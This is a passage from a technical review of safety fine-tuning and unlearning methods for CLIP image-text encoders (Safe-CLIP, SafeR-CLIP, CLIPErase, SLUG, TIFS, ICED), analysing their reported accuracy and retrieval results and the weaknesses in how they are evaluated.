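Here $v_i^\star$ is an unsafe image, $t_i$ is the safe caption assigned to it, $\mathcal{V}$ is the image encoder in training and $\mathcal{T}_0$ is the frozen text encoder. Training pulls the image's embedding towards its assigned caption with a force of $(1-p_{ii})/\tau$ and pushes it away from every other caption $j$ with a force of $p_{ij}/\tau$. The push is therefore strongest away from the other captions most similar to the image.

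Redirection is harmful when the assigned safe caption is a poor match. Yousaf and colleagues give an example from ViSU in which a caption about a gun on a table next to a child is paired with one about a cake on a table next to fruit. A caption about a child sitting at a table with food would fit much better. Suppose the unsafe image has a similarity of 0.20 to the cake caption and 0.23 to the child caption, and the temperature is 0.01. If both captions are in the batch and no others are close, the child caption gets 95% of the softmax probability. Training then pushes the image away from the child caption and towards the cake caption, which changes the image's embedding more than safety requires.

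It's unclear how often this happens. Poppi and colleagues asked 20 people to check 1,000 quadruplets, and the reviewers judged the safe and unsafe captions coherent with each other in 82.8% of cases. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, about 28,000 quadruplets have badly matched captions. For the problem to occur, a better match also has to be in the same batch, and the chance of finding any particular caption in a batch of 128 is below 0.1%. But COCO contains many similar scenes, so a batch may often include a caption that fits better than a badly matched one.

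### SafeR-CLIP's three changes

SafeR-CLIP, the method of Yousaf and colleagues, keeps the preservation terms and changes how redirection works.

1. A single targeted negative replaces the other captions in the batch. The new loss compares the unsafe image's similarity to its own unsafe caption with its similarity to the safe caption:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{\cos(\mathcal{V}(v_i^\star),\,\mathcal{T}_0(t_i^\star)) \,-\, \cos(\mathcal{V}(v_i^\star),\,\mathcal{T}_0(t_i))}\right)$$

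2. The target becomes the nearest safe caption in the whole dataset, as measured by the original text encoder, together with that caption's image. The gun caption now gets the child at the table as its target.
3. Training starts with easy pairs, whose captions are already similar. Medium pairs join in the second pass through the data and hard pairs in the third.

Adding these changes one at a time raised average zero-shot accuracy from Safe-CLIP's 52.2% to 56.4%, then 58.6%, then 60.2%. Yousaf and colleagues attribute the first gain to removing the false negatives, but weaker redirection could have reduced the damage on its own. Their published formula has no temperature. In the example above, the old loss pulls the image towards its assigned caption with a force of about 95, while the new one pulls with a force of about 0.5. The preservation terms keep their temperature, so redirection is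 now much weaker relative to preservation. Keeping the old negatives but giving the old term a smaller weight would separate the two explanations, but the paper's ablations don't include this test.

The first change alone also improved safety, raising the share of unsafe captions that retrieved the right safe image from 14.5% to 28.0%. A weaker pull doesn't explain this gain. In this test the encoder chooses from a mixture of safe and unsafe images, so a likely mistake is to pick the unsafe image paired with the caption. Safe-CLIP never uses that image as a negative, but SafeR-CLIP trains directly on the comparison between it and the safe image.

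The smaller gains are less certain because every training run used the same random seed. Using a different text encoder to find the nearest captions gave 59.0%, and averaging the three nearest targets gave 59.9%, both close to the final 60.2%. Results on a second encoder, SigLIP, which resembles CLIP but has a different training loss, give some support for the overall improvement. Its average accuracy fell from 83.8% to 71.3% with Safe-CLIP, but only to 76.6% with SafeR-CLIP.

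### Splitting the 22 points

Yousaf and colleagues also trained a control on safe data only, with the preservation terms but no redirection. The next table compares its results with the others, all for ViT-L/14. Zero-shot accuracy is an average over 11 datasets. The retrieval columns give the percentage of captions for which the encoder ranks the correct safe image first.

| Encoder | Zero-shot accuracy | ViSU, safe captions | ViSU, unsafe captions | NSFWCaps, safe captions | NSFWCaps, unsafe captions |
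|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.3 | 36.8 | 2.8 | 69.6 | 3.8 |
| CLIP, safe data only | 67.3 | 54.5 | 2.0 | 78.9 | 4.6 |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2 | 49.1 | 14.5 | 76.6 | 35.4 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2 | 52.0 | 27.9 | 81.8 | 79.5 |

Safe-CLIP loses 22.1 points of zero-shot accuracy. The control, which is fine-tuned without redirection, loses 7.0 points, so the other 15.1 appear only when redirection is added. SafeR-CLIP loses 14.1 points, 7.1 more than the control. By this comparison, it roughly halves the extra loss from redirection but does not reduce the loss from fine-tuning, which accounts for about half of its total.

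The subtraction is suggestive, but it assumes that the effects of fine-tuning and redirection add up. The redirection terms also use COCO images and captions as targets, so the full method trains on COCO more heavily than the control does. Some of the 15 points may therefore also be due to narrow data. The preservation terms also act differently in the two runs. In the control, the same-type terms counteract only the contrastive terms, while in Safe-CLIP they also counteract redirection.

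A better control would keep every loss term but replace each unsafe item with a harmless rewording or a similar harmless picture. The encoder would then get the same amount of training, with the same kinds of target, but no unsafe content.

The split also varies between datasets. On flower species, accuracy was 77.7% for CLIP, 60.5% for the control, 43.6% for Safe-CLIP and 52.3% for SafeR-CLIP. Half of Safe-CLIP's 34-point loss also appeared in the control, compared with a third on average.

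The size of the loss also depends on the training settings. Yousaf and colleagues retrained Safe-CLIP with a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 48, whereas Poppi and colleagues used 0.001 and batches of 128. Using the same settings for every method makes the comparison fairer, but the released Safe-CLIP's loss may differ from 22 points.

The seven points are the loss most likely to be avoidable, because the control retrieves almost as much unsafe content as ordinary CLIP. Preserving the encoder on more varied data might help. In Xing and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on web pairs without attacks hardly changed average accuracy. Neither redirection paper uses web data for its preservation terms, so it is not yet known whether accuracy would hold up as well alongside redirection.

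### Why retrieval makes the cost disappear

Poppi and colleagues measured retrieval and generation but not zero-shot classification. On ViSU, Safe-CLIP raises the retrieval score for safe captions from 36.8% to 49.1%. This gain alone does not show that the encoder improved in general, because ViSU's safe test images and captions come from COCO, like the data used for fine-tuning.

Redirection still lowers retrieval performance, but the loss shows only in comparison with a control that had the same preservation training and no redirection. The control reaches 54.5%, which is 5.4 points above Safe-CLIP. Fine-tuning on COCO adds about 18 points, and redirection removes less than a third of that gain.

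The OpenCLIP results support this account. OpenCLIP retrieved the right image for 49.9% of safe captions before training and 50.0% after training on safe data alone. Redirection lowered the figure to 48.3%, a small loss that was visible because COCO had brought no gain to offset it.

Tests on data other than COCO can still miss the accuracy that Safe-CLIP loses. Yousaf and colleagues built NSFWCaps from NoCaps, a set of captioned photos with many objects that COCO lacks. They used a language model to add an unsafe detail to each caption, generated matching images, and kept 1,000 quadruplets whose safe and unsafe captions were among the most similar. On NSFWCaps, Safe-CLIP still retrieves safe images better than CLIP, at 76.6% against 69.6%. The kind of task may matter more than the objects in the photos. Training on COCO teaches an encoder to match scenes with full sentences, while zero-shot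 classification often requires telling apart flowers or car models from short templates. An encoder can therefore improve at retrieval while getting worse at classification.

NSFWCaps also favours SafeR-CLIP on redirection, because SafeR-CLIP learns to redirect each caption to its nearest safe neighbour and NSFWCaps selects pairs that are close neighbours. SafeR-CLIP's score for unsafe captions is 44 points above Safe-CLIP's on NSFWCaps, compared with 13 on ViSU. The unsafe images in both datasets also come from the same generator. Still, SafeR-CLIP can ignore an added unsafe detail almost completely, since unsafe captions in NSFWCaps retrieve the right safe image nearly as often as safe captions do.

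### How much unsafe retrieval falls

Yousaf and colleagues also tested the encoders on real unsafe images from NudeNet and a list of web links, which both contain nudity, and from SMID, a research collection that includes scenes of harm and discrimination. They used each encoder to search a collection of unsafe items and 10,000 safe ones from the web. The figures show the percentage of unsafe queries that retrieved something unsafe, so lower is better.

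| Encoder | Image query, NudeNet | Image query, web links | Image query, SMID | Text query, NudeNet | Text query, web links | Text query, SMID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 94.1 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| CLIP, safe data only | 93.7 | 91.1 | 88.3 | 97.0 | 95.7 | 87.6 |
| Safe-CLIP | 13.0 | 21.1 | 14.2 | 43.1 | 41.1 | 26.6 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 10.7 | 18.5 | 3.1 | 27.0 | 37.2 | 16.9 |

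Averaged over the six tests, unsafe retrieval falls from 96% to 27% with Safe-CLIP and to 19% with SafeR-CLIP. SafeR-CLIP has the lower rate in every test and also loses eight fewer points of zero-shot accuracy, so the safety gain did not require those eight points of Safe-CLIP's loss. A DataComp encoder trained from scratch on web data filtered for unsafe content still averages 88%, so this filtering reduced unsafe retrieval much less than redirection did.

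These percentages don't measure whether the safe result is relevant. An encoder that returned the same safe image for every unsafe query would score 0%, the best possible result. The ViSU column for unsafe captions is a stricter test because the encoder has to retrieve the specific safe image paired with each caption, and SafeR-CLIP does so only 28% of the time. Some of these failures may come from badly matched pairs in ViSU, which no encoder could be expected to retrieve correctly.

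The measured safety gain also varies between evaluations. Poppi and colleagues used the same three sources but got much lower scores for unmodified CLIP, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Unsafe text queries retrieved NudeNet images 57.1% of the time with CLIP and 8.4% with Safe-CLIP. When SMID images were the queries, the rate fell only from 41.4% to 34.5%. They report a reduction of more than 30 points in every setting, for both image and text queries, but the SMID result contradicts this.

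### An outside test of Safe-CLIP

Abad Rocamora and colleagues included an encoder they call SafeCLIP in their tests of LEAF. Their list of models identifies it as the ViT-L/14 version that Poppi and colleagues' group released, so it is the original Safe-CLIP, not Yousaf and colleagues' retrained copy. The tests are a useful outside check because Abad Rocamora and colleagues had no competing method for removing unsafe content.

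They report that Safe-CLIP was considerably less accurate than other CLIP variants at sorting news articles by topic, even on texts without typos. The task differs from those in the 11-dataset average, but the result also suggests damage outside the training data. News reports often describe wars, crimes and injuries, which belong to Safe-CLIP's unsafe categories. Some of the loss may therefore come from redirecting texts that a user would want the encoder to understand.

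Safe-CLIP's loss is smaller in tests with an image generator, but again larger on captions from outside COCO. A separate CLIP encoder scored how well each generated image matched its caption. Images generated with the original text encoder scored 31.50 for COCO captions and 33.27 for captions from Flickr30k, another photo collection. With Safe-CLIP's text encoder, the score fell by 0.54 on COCO and by 1.11 on Flickr30k.

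Safe-CLIP is also less sensitive to typing errors than CLIP, although it wasn't trained for that. After an attack changed one character in a COCO caption, the altered caption's embedding had an average similarity of 0.72 to the original, compared with 0.56 for CLIP. This may not be an improvement, because redirection trains a text encoder to ignore some differences between sentences. If the encoder now places all sentences closer together, it would resist typing errors but also distinguish topics less well. The lower accuracy on news fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since Abad Rocamora and colleagues don't report how similar unrelated sentences are.

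### Alternatives to fine-tuning towards safe targets

A developer could filter the encoder's inputs or outputs without changing its weights. Safe items that pass the filter would keep their original embeddings. Poppi and colleagues prefer to change the weights because a user can disable a filter by editing the code that runs the model. That advantage is limited for CLIP, since anyone who can edit the code can also load the original encoder, which is public.

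D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Vision-Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation*, alter weights associated with unsafe content when the model runs, without any training. Their method should avoid the accuracy and transfer losses caused by fine-tuning on COCO, although it can still harm performance on ordinary images if the model uses the same weights for them. Yousaf and colleagues call the method efficient but say that it improves safety only a little and doesn't generalise well across tasks.

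In *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025), Tobia Poppi, who also worked on Safe-CLIP, and colleagues propose changing the geometry of the embedding space. In hyperbolic space, the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, so distances work differently than in CLIP's usual space. According to Yousaf and colleagues, the method is currently incompatible with downstream applications. If so, it doesn't meet Safe-CLIP's utility requirement, and its main drawback would be the need to rebuild or retrain existing systems, which a zero-shot average doesn't measure.

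Yousaf and colleagues developed a method that competes with both of these and give no accuracy figures for either, so their judgments don't show which approach loses the least accuracy. A fair comparison would test all three methods on the same 11 datasets and the same unsafe queries, and would include a control trained only on safe data for each method that involves training.

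## Deleting classes, subgroups and pairs: forget-and-retain tests

Redirection moves each unsafe image's embedding towards a safe caption. Deletion usually has no such target, because the developer only wants an image and its text to stop matching. Many encoders would meet that goal, including one that matches nothing at all, so deletion methods combine a forgetting step with some protection for everything else the encoder has learned.

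After deletion, researchers usually test the encoder on the forget set and the retain set. But training on the retain set can maintain or even raise the encoder's score on that set while it loses most of its ability on other data.

### Breaking the match between image and text

MultiDelete, which Cheng and Amiri introduced in 2023, trains the model to treat forgotten pairs like randomly drawn images and texts that don't belong together. As Lin and colleagues summarise it, the method also preserves the separate image and text embeddings of the retain set. But according to *CLIPErase*, using random pairs can fail on small or unbalanced datasets.

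CLIPErase lowers the similarity of the forgotten pairs directly. With $v_i$ and $t_i$ as the image and text embeddings of forgotten pair $i$, both of length 1, and $N_f$ as the number of such pairs, its loss is

$$L = L_{\text{retention}} + \frac{3}{N_f}\sum_{i} v_i\cdot t_i + 3\,L_{\text{consistency}}$$

The middle term is the forgetting module. The retention module is CLIP's contrastive loss on the retain set. The consistency module converts each retained embedding into a set of probabilities and penalises the KL divergence between the original encoder's probabilities and the new encoder's, separately for images and texts.

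The forgetting term keeps falling until the similarity reaches −1. Unrelated images and texts in CLIP usually have a small positive similarity, so a pair is effectively forgotten long before that point. Lowering the similarity further moves the embeddings without making the deletion more complete, and the other two modules have to limit the resulting damage.

### Limiting which weights change

SLUG, the method in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, changes a single layer in a single step. It computes the gradient $g_f$ of a loss on the forget set and the gradient $g_r$ of the contrastive loss on about 7,900 ordinary web pairs. For each layer $l$ with weights $\theta_l$, it then calculates

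$$\text{importance} = \frac{\|g_{f,l}\|}{\|\theta_l\|}, \qquad \text{alignment} = \cos(g_{f,l},\, g_{r,l})$$

A good layer to edit has high importance and low alignment. Moving the layer a small distance $\lambda$ along $g_{f,l}$ changes the retained loss by about $\lambda\, g_{f,l}\cdot g_{r,l}$, which is zero when the two gradients are at right angles. SLUG selects the layer as follows:

1. Keep every layer that no other layer beats on both measures.
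2. For each of these, use a binary search to find a step just large enough to bring accuracy on the target to zero.
3. Choose the layer that leaves the highest accuracy on ordinary test images.

The method needs both importance and alignment to choose the layer. After it deleted a celebrity's identity, ImageNet accuracy was 59.96%, close to the original 60.12%. Choosing the layer by importance alone reduced accuracy to 21.04%, by alignment alone to 31.08%, and at random to 33.38%.

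Kravets and Namboodiri, in *Zero-Shot Class Unlearning in CLIP with Synthetic Samples*, delete a class without any real images of it. They generate synthetic examples and apply Lipschitz regularisation, which compares how far the output moves with how far the input moved. For an input $x$ and random noise $n$, the quantity to reduce is

$$\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|n\|}$$

Reducing it makes the model respond less to the details of the target class. Lin and colleagues tested a version called CLIP-LIP, which leaves the image encoder unchanged and alters only the text encoder's last projection, in a small number of directions.

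### Deleting part of a class

In *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*, Lin and colleagues present a three-stage subgroup method called TIFS. In their main example, the target is the box turtle and the retain set is three other kinds of turtle.

- Forgetting. For each layer, TIFS divides the average squared gradient on the box turtles by the same quantity on the other turtles. It trains only the layers with the highest ratios, and lowers the similarity between the box turtles and their shared label.
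- Reminding. TIFS then trains on the other turtles, after adding small changes to their photos. These changes make the average and spread of the encoder's internal features match values that the encoder stored during pretraining, so the photos look more like the original training data.
- Restoring. Finally, TIFS mixes the altered weights with the original ones and picks the proportion that gives the best accuracy on a small calibration set.

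The second stage relies on batch normalisation, which stores those values. CLIP's ResNet encoders have it, but the more widely used ViT versions don't, so TIFS would need a different second stage for them. The third stage's rule rewards accuracy on the calibration set and has no term for forgetting, so restoring the original weights completely would often score well. In practice, the chosen mixtures kept accuracy on the target at or near zero.

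ICED, the method of Lin and colleagues, is meant to delete one concept from an image and keep the others, such as deleting the turtle from an image of a turtle on grass but keeping the grass. It uses ChatGPT to describe the forget set and turns the descriptions into a list of concepts. Because CLIP places images and texts in somewhat different regions of the embedding space, ICED subtracts the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average concept embedding from each concept embedding. It then writes each image as a weighted sum of concepts, the form its selectivity theorem relies on.

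Three loss terms train the image encoder while the text encoder stays fixed. One separates the target concept from the rest of the image's embedding. The second, intra-image preservation, pulls the image towards an embedding rebuilt without the target and its synonyms:

$$L_{\text{intra}} = \left\| f(x) - \text{normalise}\big(C\,w_{\text{kept}} + \mu\big) \right\|^2$$

Here $C$ contains the concept vectors, $w_{\text{kept}}$ contains the image's weights with the target's set to zero, and $\mu$ is the average image embedding. The remaining term is the contrastive loss on the retain set. Intra-image preservation therefore specifies where the image's embedding should move, much as redirection does, and it needs no retained photos.

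### Good retained scores from a ruined encoder

Lin and colleagues tried to delete the airplane class of CIFAR-10 from RN50, a version of CLIP with a ResNet image encoder. The retain set is the other nine classes. Food, STL, ObjectNet and ImageNet were not used in the training, so their scores measure cross-dataset transfer. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Airplane | Other nine classes | Food | STL | ObjectNet | ImageNet |
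|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unmodified | 54.10 | 66.61 | 76.49 | 93.75 | 25.83 | 53.81 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 22.40 | 63.29 | 1.70 | 45.20 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.90 | 27.01 | 1.82 | 34.16 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| CLIP-LIP | 67.80 | 68.44 | 76.78 | 93.66 | 25.91 | 53.85 |
| ICED | 1.20 | 74.61 | 74.67 | 89.70 | 24.34 | 52.04 |

Plain fine-tuning trains the encoder only on the nine retained CIFAR-10 classes, with the aim that it forgets the tenth. Retained accuracy falls by just 3.3 points, but ImageNet accuracy falls from 53.81% to zero, so the encoder can now do little except sort CIFAR-10 pictures. A forget-and-retain test on CIFAR-10 alone would not show this loss, and the deletion would look mild and incomplete.

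*Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* reports a more extreme example. The same kind of fine-tuning raised retained accuracy from 70.4% to 92.6%, its highest value, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 59.8% to 0.3%.

The choice of training data probably matters more than fine-tuning itself. *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* includes a control that trains a ViT-B/32 encoder on ordinary image-text pairs from the web. ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 60%, but the encoder still recognised the celebrity it was meant to forget in 66% of photos, down from 73%.

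Part of the collapse on CIFAR-10 may come from batch normalisation. Standard training code overwrites the feature averages stored during pretraining, here with averages from enlarged 32-by-32-pixel images. This could ruin an encoder even if its weights barely changed. Repeating the experiment with the stored averages fixed would show how much of the loss comes from the weights.

### Protection from the retain set and from the image itself

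ICED's ablation separates the effects of its two protective terms. It uses the same airplane task.

| Loss terms | Airplane | Other nine classes | Food | STL | ObjectNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting only | 0.00 | 40.53 | 71.61 | 80.40 | 19.78 | 41.80 |
| Forgetting and retain set | 0.00 | 70.92 | 65.97 | 81.11 | 15.78 | 41.81 |
| Forgetting and intra-image | 0.00 | 55.92 | 75.70 | 85.71 | 23.48 | 49.60 |
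| All three | 1.20 | 74.61 | 74.67 | 89.70 | 24.34 | 52.04 |

Adding the retain set to the forgetting loss raises retained accuracy from 40.53% to 70.92%, above the original 66.61%. But this 30-point gain is on data that the encoder trained on. Accuracy falls further on two datasets that it didn't train on, from 19.78% to 15.78% on ObjectNet and by almost six points on Food. ImageNet accuracy doesn't change.

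Intra-image preservation raises retained accuracy half as much as the retain set does, but it improves accuracy on every other dataset, including gains of 7.8 points on ImageNet and 3.7 on ObjectNet. A developer who compared the two terms by retained accuracy would choose the wrong one, unless the encoder was used only to classify CIFAR-10. The two terms work best together, possibly because the intra-image term keeps the embeddings from drifting while the retain set helps separate the nine classes.

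Retained accuracy could also rise without any training on retained data, because deleting a class removes a competing label. If the original encoder labelled some photos of birds as airplanes, those photos may get the right label once nothing matches "airplane". To control for this, one could score the original encoder on the nine remaining classes with the airplane sentence removed from the list. Any gain over that score would reflect a real change in how the encoder handles those classes. Lin and colleagues' tables don't include this control.

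### Eighteen points of improvement after deletion

CLIPErase's best-known result also comes from testing on the dataset it trained on. Deleting a class from CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy on that class from 86.08% to zero and raised the retained average from 72.85% to 90.99%. *CLIPErase* credits its retention and consistency modules, which it says safeguard retained knowledge and improve alignment. But the training made 20 passes over CIFAR-100, so the 18-point rise mostly reflects fine-tuning on that dataset. GradDiff, a simpler method that raises errors on the forget set and lowers them on the retain set, reached a retained average of 89.96%.

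The ablation makes the result harder to explain. Retained accuracy was 64.12% with the forgetting module alone, 73.14% after adding the retention module, and 90.80% after adding the consistency module as well. The consistency module only penalises departures from the original encoder, which scored 72.85%, so there is no obvious reason for it to raise accuracy 18 points above the original's. It might let the encoder train on the retention loss for longer before becoming unstable, but the ablation doesn't test that.

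The headline figure is also unusually high. The retained average was 91.38% after deleting "apple" but only about 78% after deleting "camel", "mountain", "porcupine" or "television". The mean across the five target classes is 80.89%.

Results are quite different on Flickr30K, a collection of photos with full-sentence captions. Here the deletion request covered every pair that mentions one concept, about 1% of the data. The table shows how often the right item ranked first in a search.

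| Encoder | Image search, forget set | Image search, retain set | Text search, forget set | Text search, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unmodified | 28.61 | 22.76 | 25.04 | 19.11 |
| GradDiff | 2.67 | 16.26 | 2.05 | 14.10 |
| CLIPErase | 3.37 | 17.71 | 2.35 | 13.82 |

CLIPErase loses about five points on retained pairs in both image search (22% of the original score) and text search (28%). It also trained on retained Flickr30K pairs, but varied captions are much harder to learn than 99 class names, and the learning rate was a hundred times lower. Training therefore had less chance to raise the retained score and mask the damage. These losses may still underestimate transfer loss, since *CLIPErase* reports no test on a dataset that the encoder didn't train on.

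### A comparison with borrowed numbers

Lin and colleagues also compare ICED with TIFS on box turtles, again with RN50. According to their table, TIFS lowers accuracy on box turtles from 68% to zero and on the other turtles from 48.67% to 44.67%. The loss on the other turtles is small, but accuracy on ObjectNet falls by more than a third, from 25.83% to 16.95%. With ICED, accuracy is 1.2% on box turtles, 50.68% on the other turtles and 20.91% on ObjectNet.

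*Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* reports TIFS results for two targets, box turtles and marmosets (a kind of monkey). The TIFS figures probably don't come from the box turtle test. The next table gives each score as a percentage of the original encoder's score, counting any gain as 100.

| Test images | TIFS on marmosets, original paper | TIFS on "box turtles", Lin and colleagues | TIFS on box turtles, original paper | ICED on box turtles |
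|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related subgroups | 91.7 | 91.78 | 98.7 | 100.00 |
| ImageNet | 91.1 | 91.14 | 84.6 | 97.09 |
| Food | 100.0 | 100.00 | 82.9 | 93.69 |
| STL | 88.6 | 88.59 | 95.2 | 97.44 |
| ObjectNet | 65.6 | 65.62 | 62.6 | 80.95 |

The first two columns agree in every row. It looks as if someone multiplied the published marmoset percentages by the new baselines. TIFS's scores on the airplane task match the published percentages in the same way. Lin and colleagues state that they evaluated all baselines on the same splits, but a new run is unlikely to reproduce another paper's percentages so closely on every dataset.

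The broad finding still holds, because TIFS's own box-turtle results show a similar loss on ObjectNet, from 68.9% to 43.1%. The size of ICED's advantage is less certain. With the original paper's figures for box turtles, ICED's lead in overall score grows from 3.6 to 8.7 points on RN50 but shrinks from 7.6 to 2.6 points on the larger RN101. These comparisons are also rough. Unmodified RN50 scores 68.9% on ObjectNet in one paper and 25.83% in the other, so the two papers must have tested it differently.

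Results for CLIP-LIP vary even more. When Lin and colleagues used it to delete box turtles from RN50, accuracy on box turtles fell from 68% to 37%, and accuracy on food photos stayed at about 76%. In *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*, it cut accuracy on box turtles to 1.9% and accuracy on food photos from 60.9% to 6.9%.

Both outcomes may be accurate, because the strength of a deletion depends on the method's settings. *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* tested gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, at two learning rates. ImageNet accuracy was 35.88% at the higher rate and 60.03% at a tenth of it, and at both rates the encoder no longer ranked the celebrity first. A table with one row per method therefore compares settings as well as methods. It would be fairer to tune every method to the same forget accuracy and then compare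 how much performance each loses elsewhere.

### A score that rewards doing nothing

The overall scores for TIFS and ICED average seven numbers. One is the share of target accuracy that the deletion removed. The other six are shares of original accuracy that the encoder kept on other image sets, capped at 100%:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{7}\left[\left(1-\frac{a_T'}{a_T}\right) + \sum_{k=1}^{6}\min\left(\frac{a_k'}{a_k},\,1\right)\right]$$

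Here $a$ is an accuracy before deletion, $a'$ is the same accuracy afterwards, and $T$ is the target. The cap stops a gain on the retain set from cancelling a loss elsewhere, but it also hides the gain, which is often the clearest sign that the encoder has been fitted to the retain set. For example, ICED's 74.61% on the nine CIFAR-10 classes and the original 66.61% both count as 100.

A more serious problem is that the score gives forgetting too little weight. An untouched encoder, which has forgotten nothing and kept everything, scores 6/7, or 85.7%. TIFS removes box turtles completely from RN50, yet its published score is 85.9%, only 0.2 points higher. On the airplane task, CLIP-LIP scored 82.08% even though its accuracy on airplanes went up.

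ICED's 94.56% on box turtles is well above that baseline, so the score does distinguish ICED from doing nothing. But a developer should look at forgetting and collateral loss separately and decide how much of each is acceptable. A fixed average can't replace that decision, because the harm from keeping an unwanted concept depends on the concept.

The scores also don't establish what the encoder has forgotten. After TIFS deleted CIFAR-10 airplanes from RN50, accuracy on those pictures fell from 81.3% to 7.6%, while accuracy on ImageNet's airplanes fell only from 53.6% to 49.8%. The encoder has mostly lost the link between the word "airplane" and small, blurry images of airplanes. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* counts this as precise forgetting, which is correct if the request covered only the CIFAR-10 pictures, but the deletion failed if the request was to remove airplanes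 in general.

### How averages hide damaged neighbours

When $m$ out of $n$ remaining classes lose $d$ points each and the others don't change, the average falls by

$$\frac{m\,d}{n}$$

Deleting one ImageNet class leaves 999. If 10 of them lose 50 points of accuracy each, the average falls by 10 × 50 / 999, or about 0.5 points. In a results table, this would look like a nearly perfect deletion. Such a concentrated loss could realistically happen, because collateral loss tends to fall on concepts that overlap with the target.

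SLUG's ImageNet results show how a small drop in average accuracy could hide large losses on a few classes. SLUG deleted seven classes, one at a time, from a ViT-B/32 encoder. Accuracy on each deleted class fell to zero, and average accuracy on the others fell by 0.03 to 2.03 points from the original 60.16%. The last column gives the number of classes that would have to lose 50 points each to produce that average drop.

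| Deleted class | Average loss on the others, in points | Equivalent classes losing 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 0.03 | under 1 |
| Rifle | 0.08 | 2 |
| Revolver | 0.22 | 4 |
| Beach | 0.62 | 12 |
| School bus | 0.66 | 13 |
| Basketball | 0.98 | 20 |
| Castle | 2.03 | 41 |

The last column shows one way the loss could be distributed, but the same average could also result from a small loss spread over all 999 classes. ImageNet also contains palaces and monasteries, and the model could lose nearly all recognition of both within the two-point drop for "castle". The 0.03-point drop for "sunglasses" is more reassuring because it leaves little room for damage to a neighbouring class, unless other classes improved at the same time.

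*Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* reports accuracy on related classes after three of SLUG's deletions. It was 43.59% after deleting "revolver", 73.63% after "basketball" and 86.21% after "school bus". The paper takes these scores as evidence that the encoder keeps its ability on related classes, but gives none for the same classes before deletion, so 43.59% could mean no loss or a large one. Guns may already have been hard for this encoder, as its accuracy on "rifle" was only 42.86% before deletion.

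The sample is too small to give reliable scores for single classes. The developers used 10,000 validation images, about ten per class, and a score of 42.86% is consistent with three correct answers out of seven. With seven images, even a forget accuracy of zero is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 35% at the 95% confidence level. ImageNet's full validation set has 50 images per class, which would make scores for single neighbouring classes much more useful.

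SLUG's layer selection shares this weakness because the gradient $g_r$ is an average over the whole retain set. A step at right angles to $g_r$ leaves the average retained loss unchanged to a first approximation, but it can raise the loss on one class and lower it on another by the same amount. A random sample of 7,900 web pairs may also contain very few neighbours of the target, which would then hardly affect $g_r$.

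Tests on deleting people show the same gap between the loss in average accuracy and the loss on similar classes. When SLUG deleted celebrities from the encoder, accuracy fell by 0.16 points on ImageNet and by 3.06 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photos. If the forgotten person is one of the 100 people tested on CelebA, about 0.7 points of that loss come from that person and the rest from other people's faces. Gradient ascent at the lower learning rate reduced accuracy by only 0.09 points on ImageNet but by 7.5 on CelebA. Judged by ImageNet alone, it looks slightly safer than SLUG, although it does more than twice as much damage on faces.

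Subgroup tests measure the effect on neighbours more directly, since the retain set consists of them. Gradient ascent on box turtles cut RN50's accuracy on the other turtles by 81%, from 70.3% to 13.3%, and its accuracy on ImageNet as a whole by 30%, from 59.8% to 42.1%. But if a method such as TIFS trains on the other turtles, their score doesn't show what happens to a neighbour that the developer forgot to include. Keeping one kind of turtle out of the training would test that.

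Gains in other classes can hide damage to neighbouring classes even more effectively than averaging over many classes can. CLIPErase raised average accuracy on the 99 retained CIFAR-100 classes by 18.14 points, but the average would be the same if five of those classes had lost 50 points each and the other 94 had gained 21.8 each. On CIFAR-10, ICED raised accuracy over all ten classes from 65.37% to 67.27% even though accuracy on the class it deliberately removed fell to 1.2%, so an average can easily hide the accidental loss of a class too.

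Fixing this takes little extra work, because the researchers already have the predictions. They could report the change in each class's score, the largest losses, and the number of classes that lost more than, say, ten points. They would need enough images per class and the same scores from before the deletion.

### Deleting pairs that were wrong

Deletion doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Web data contain many mismatched pairs, such as a photo of a beach with a caption about free delivery. Training on such a pair pulls together two embeddings that should be far apart.

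These mismatched pairs can have more influence than their number suggests. As in redirection, the contrastive loss pulls a pair together with a force of $(1-p)/\tau$, where $p$ is the paired text's current share of the softmax probability. At a temperature of 0.01, that force is 10 for a pair the encoder has learned well ($p$ = 0.9) and almost 100 for a mismatched pair with $p$ near zero. The encoder can bring a mismatched pair together only by distorting embeddings that other images and texts depend on, so undoing the distortion may help the pairs around it.

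Noisy Correspondence Unlearning, a 2025 method, applies this idea to CLIP, and its developers report that removing the influence of mismatched pairs improves the encoder. Some of the gain in any such experiment may come from further training on good pairs, so the fair comparison is with an encoder that had the same training without the forgetting step. The benefit also depends on correctly identifying mismatched pairs, since deleting an unusual but accurate caption would remove something useful.

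Classes deleted in these tests, such as "castle" and "box turtle", fit well with their neighbours and share features with them, whereas the mismatched captions removed in other kinds of deletion conflict with what the encoder learned from other data. Requests to delete personal information usually concern correct associations, such as a person's real phone number, so deleting them repairs no error and there is no reason to expect the encoder to improve.

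## Deleting personal associations: comparison with a model that never saw them

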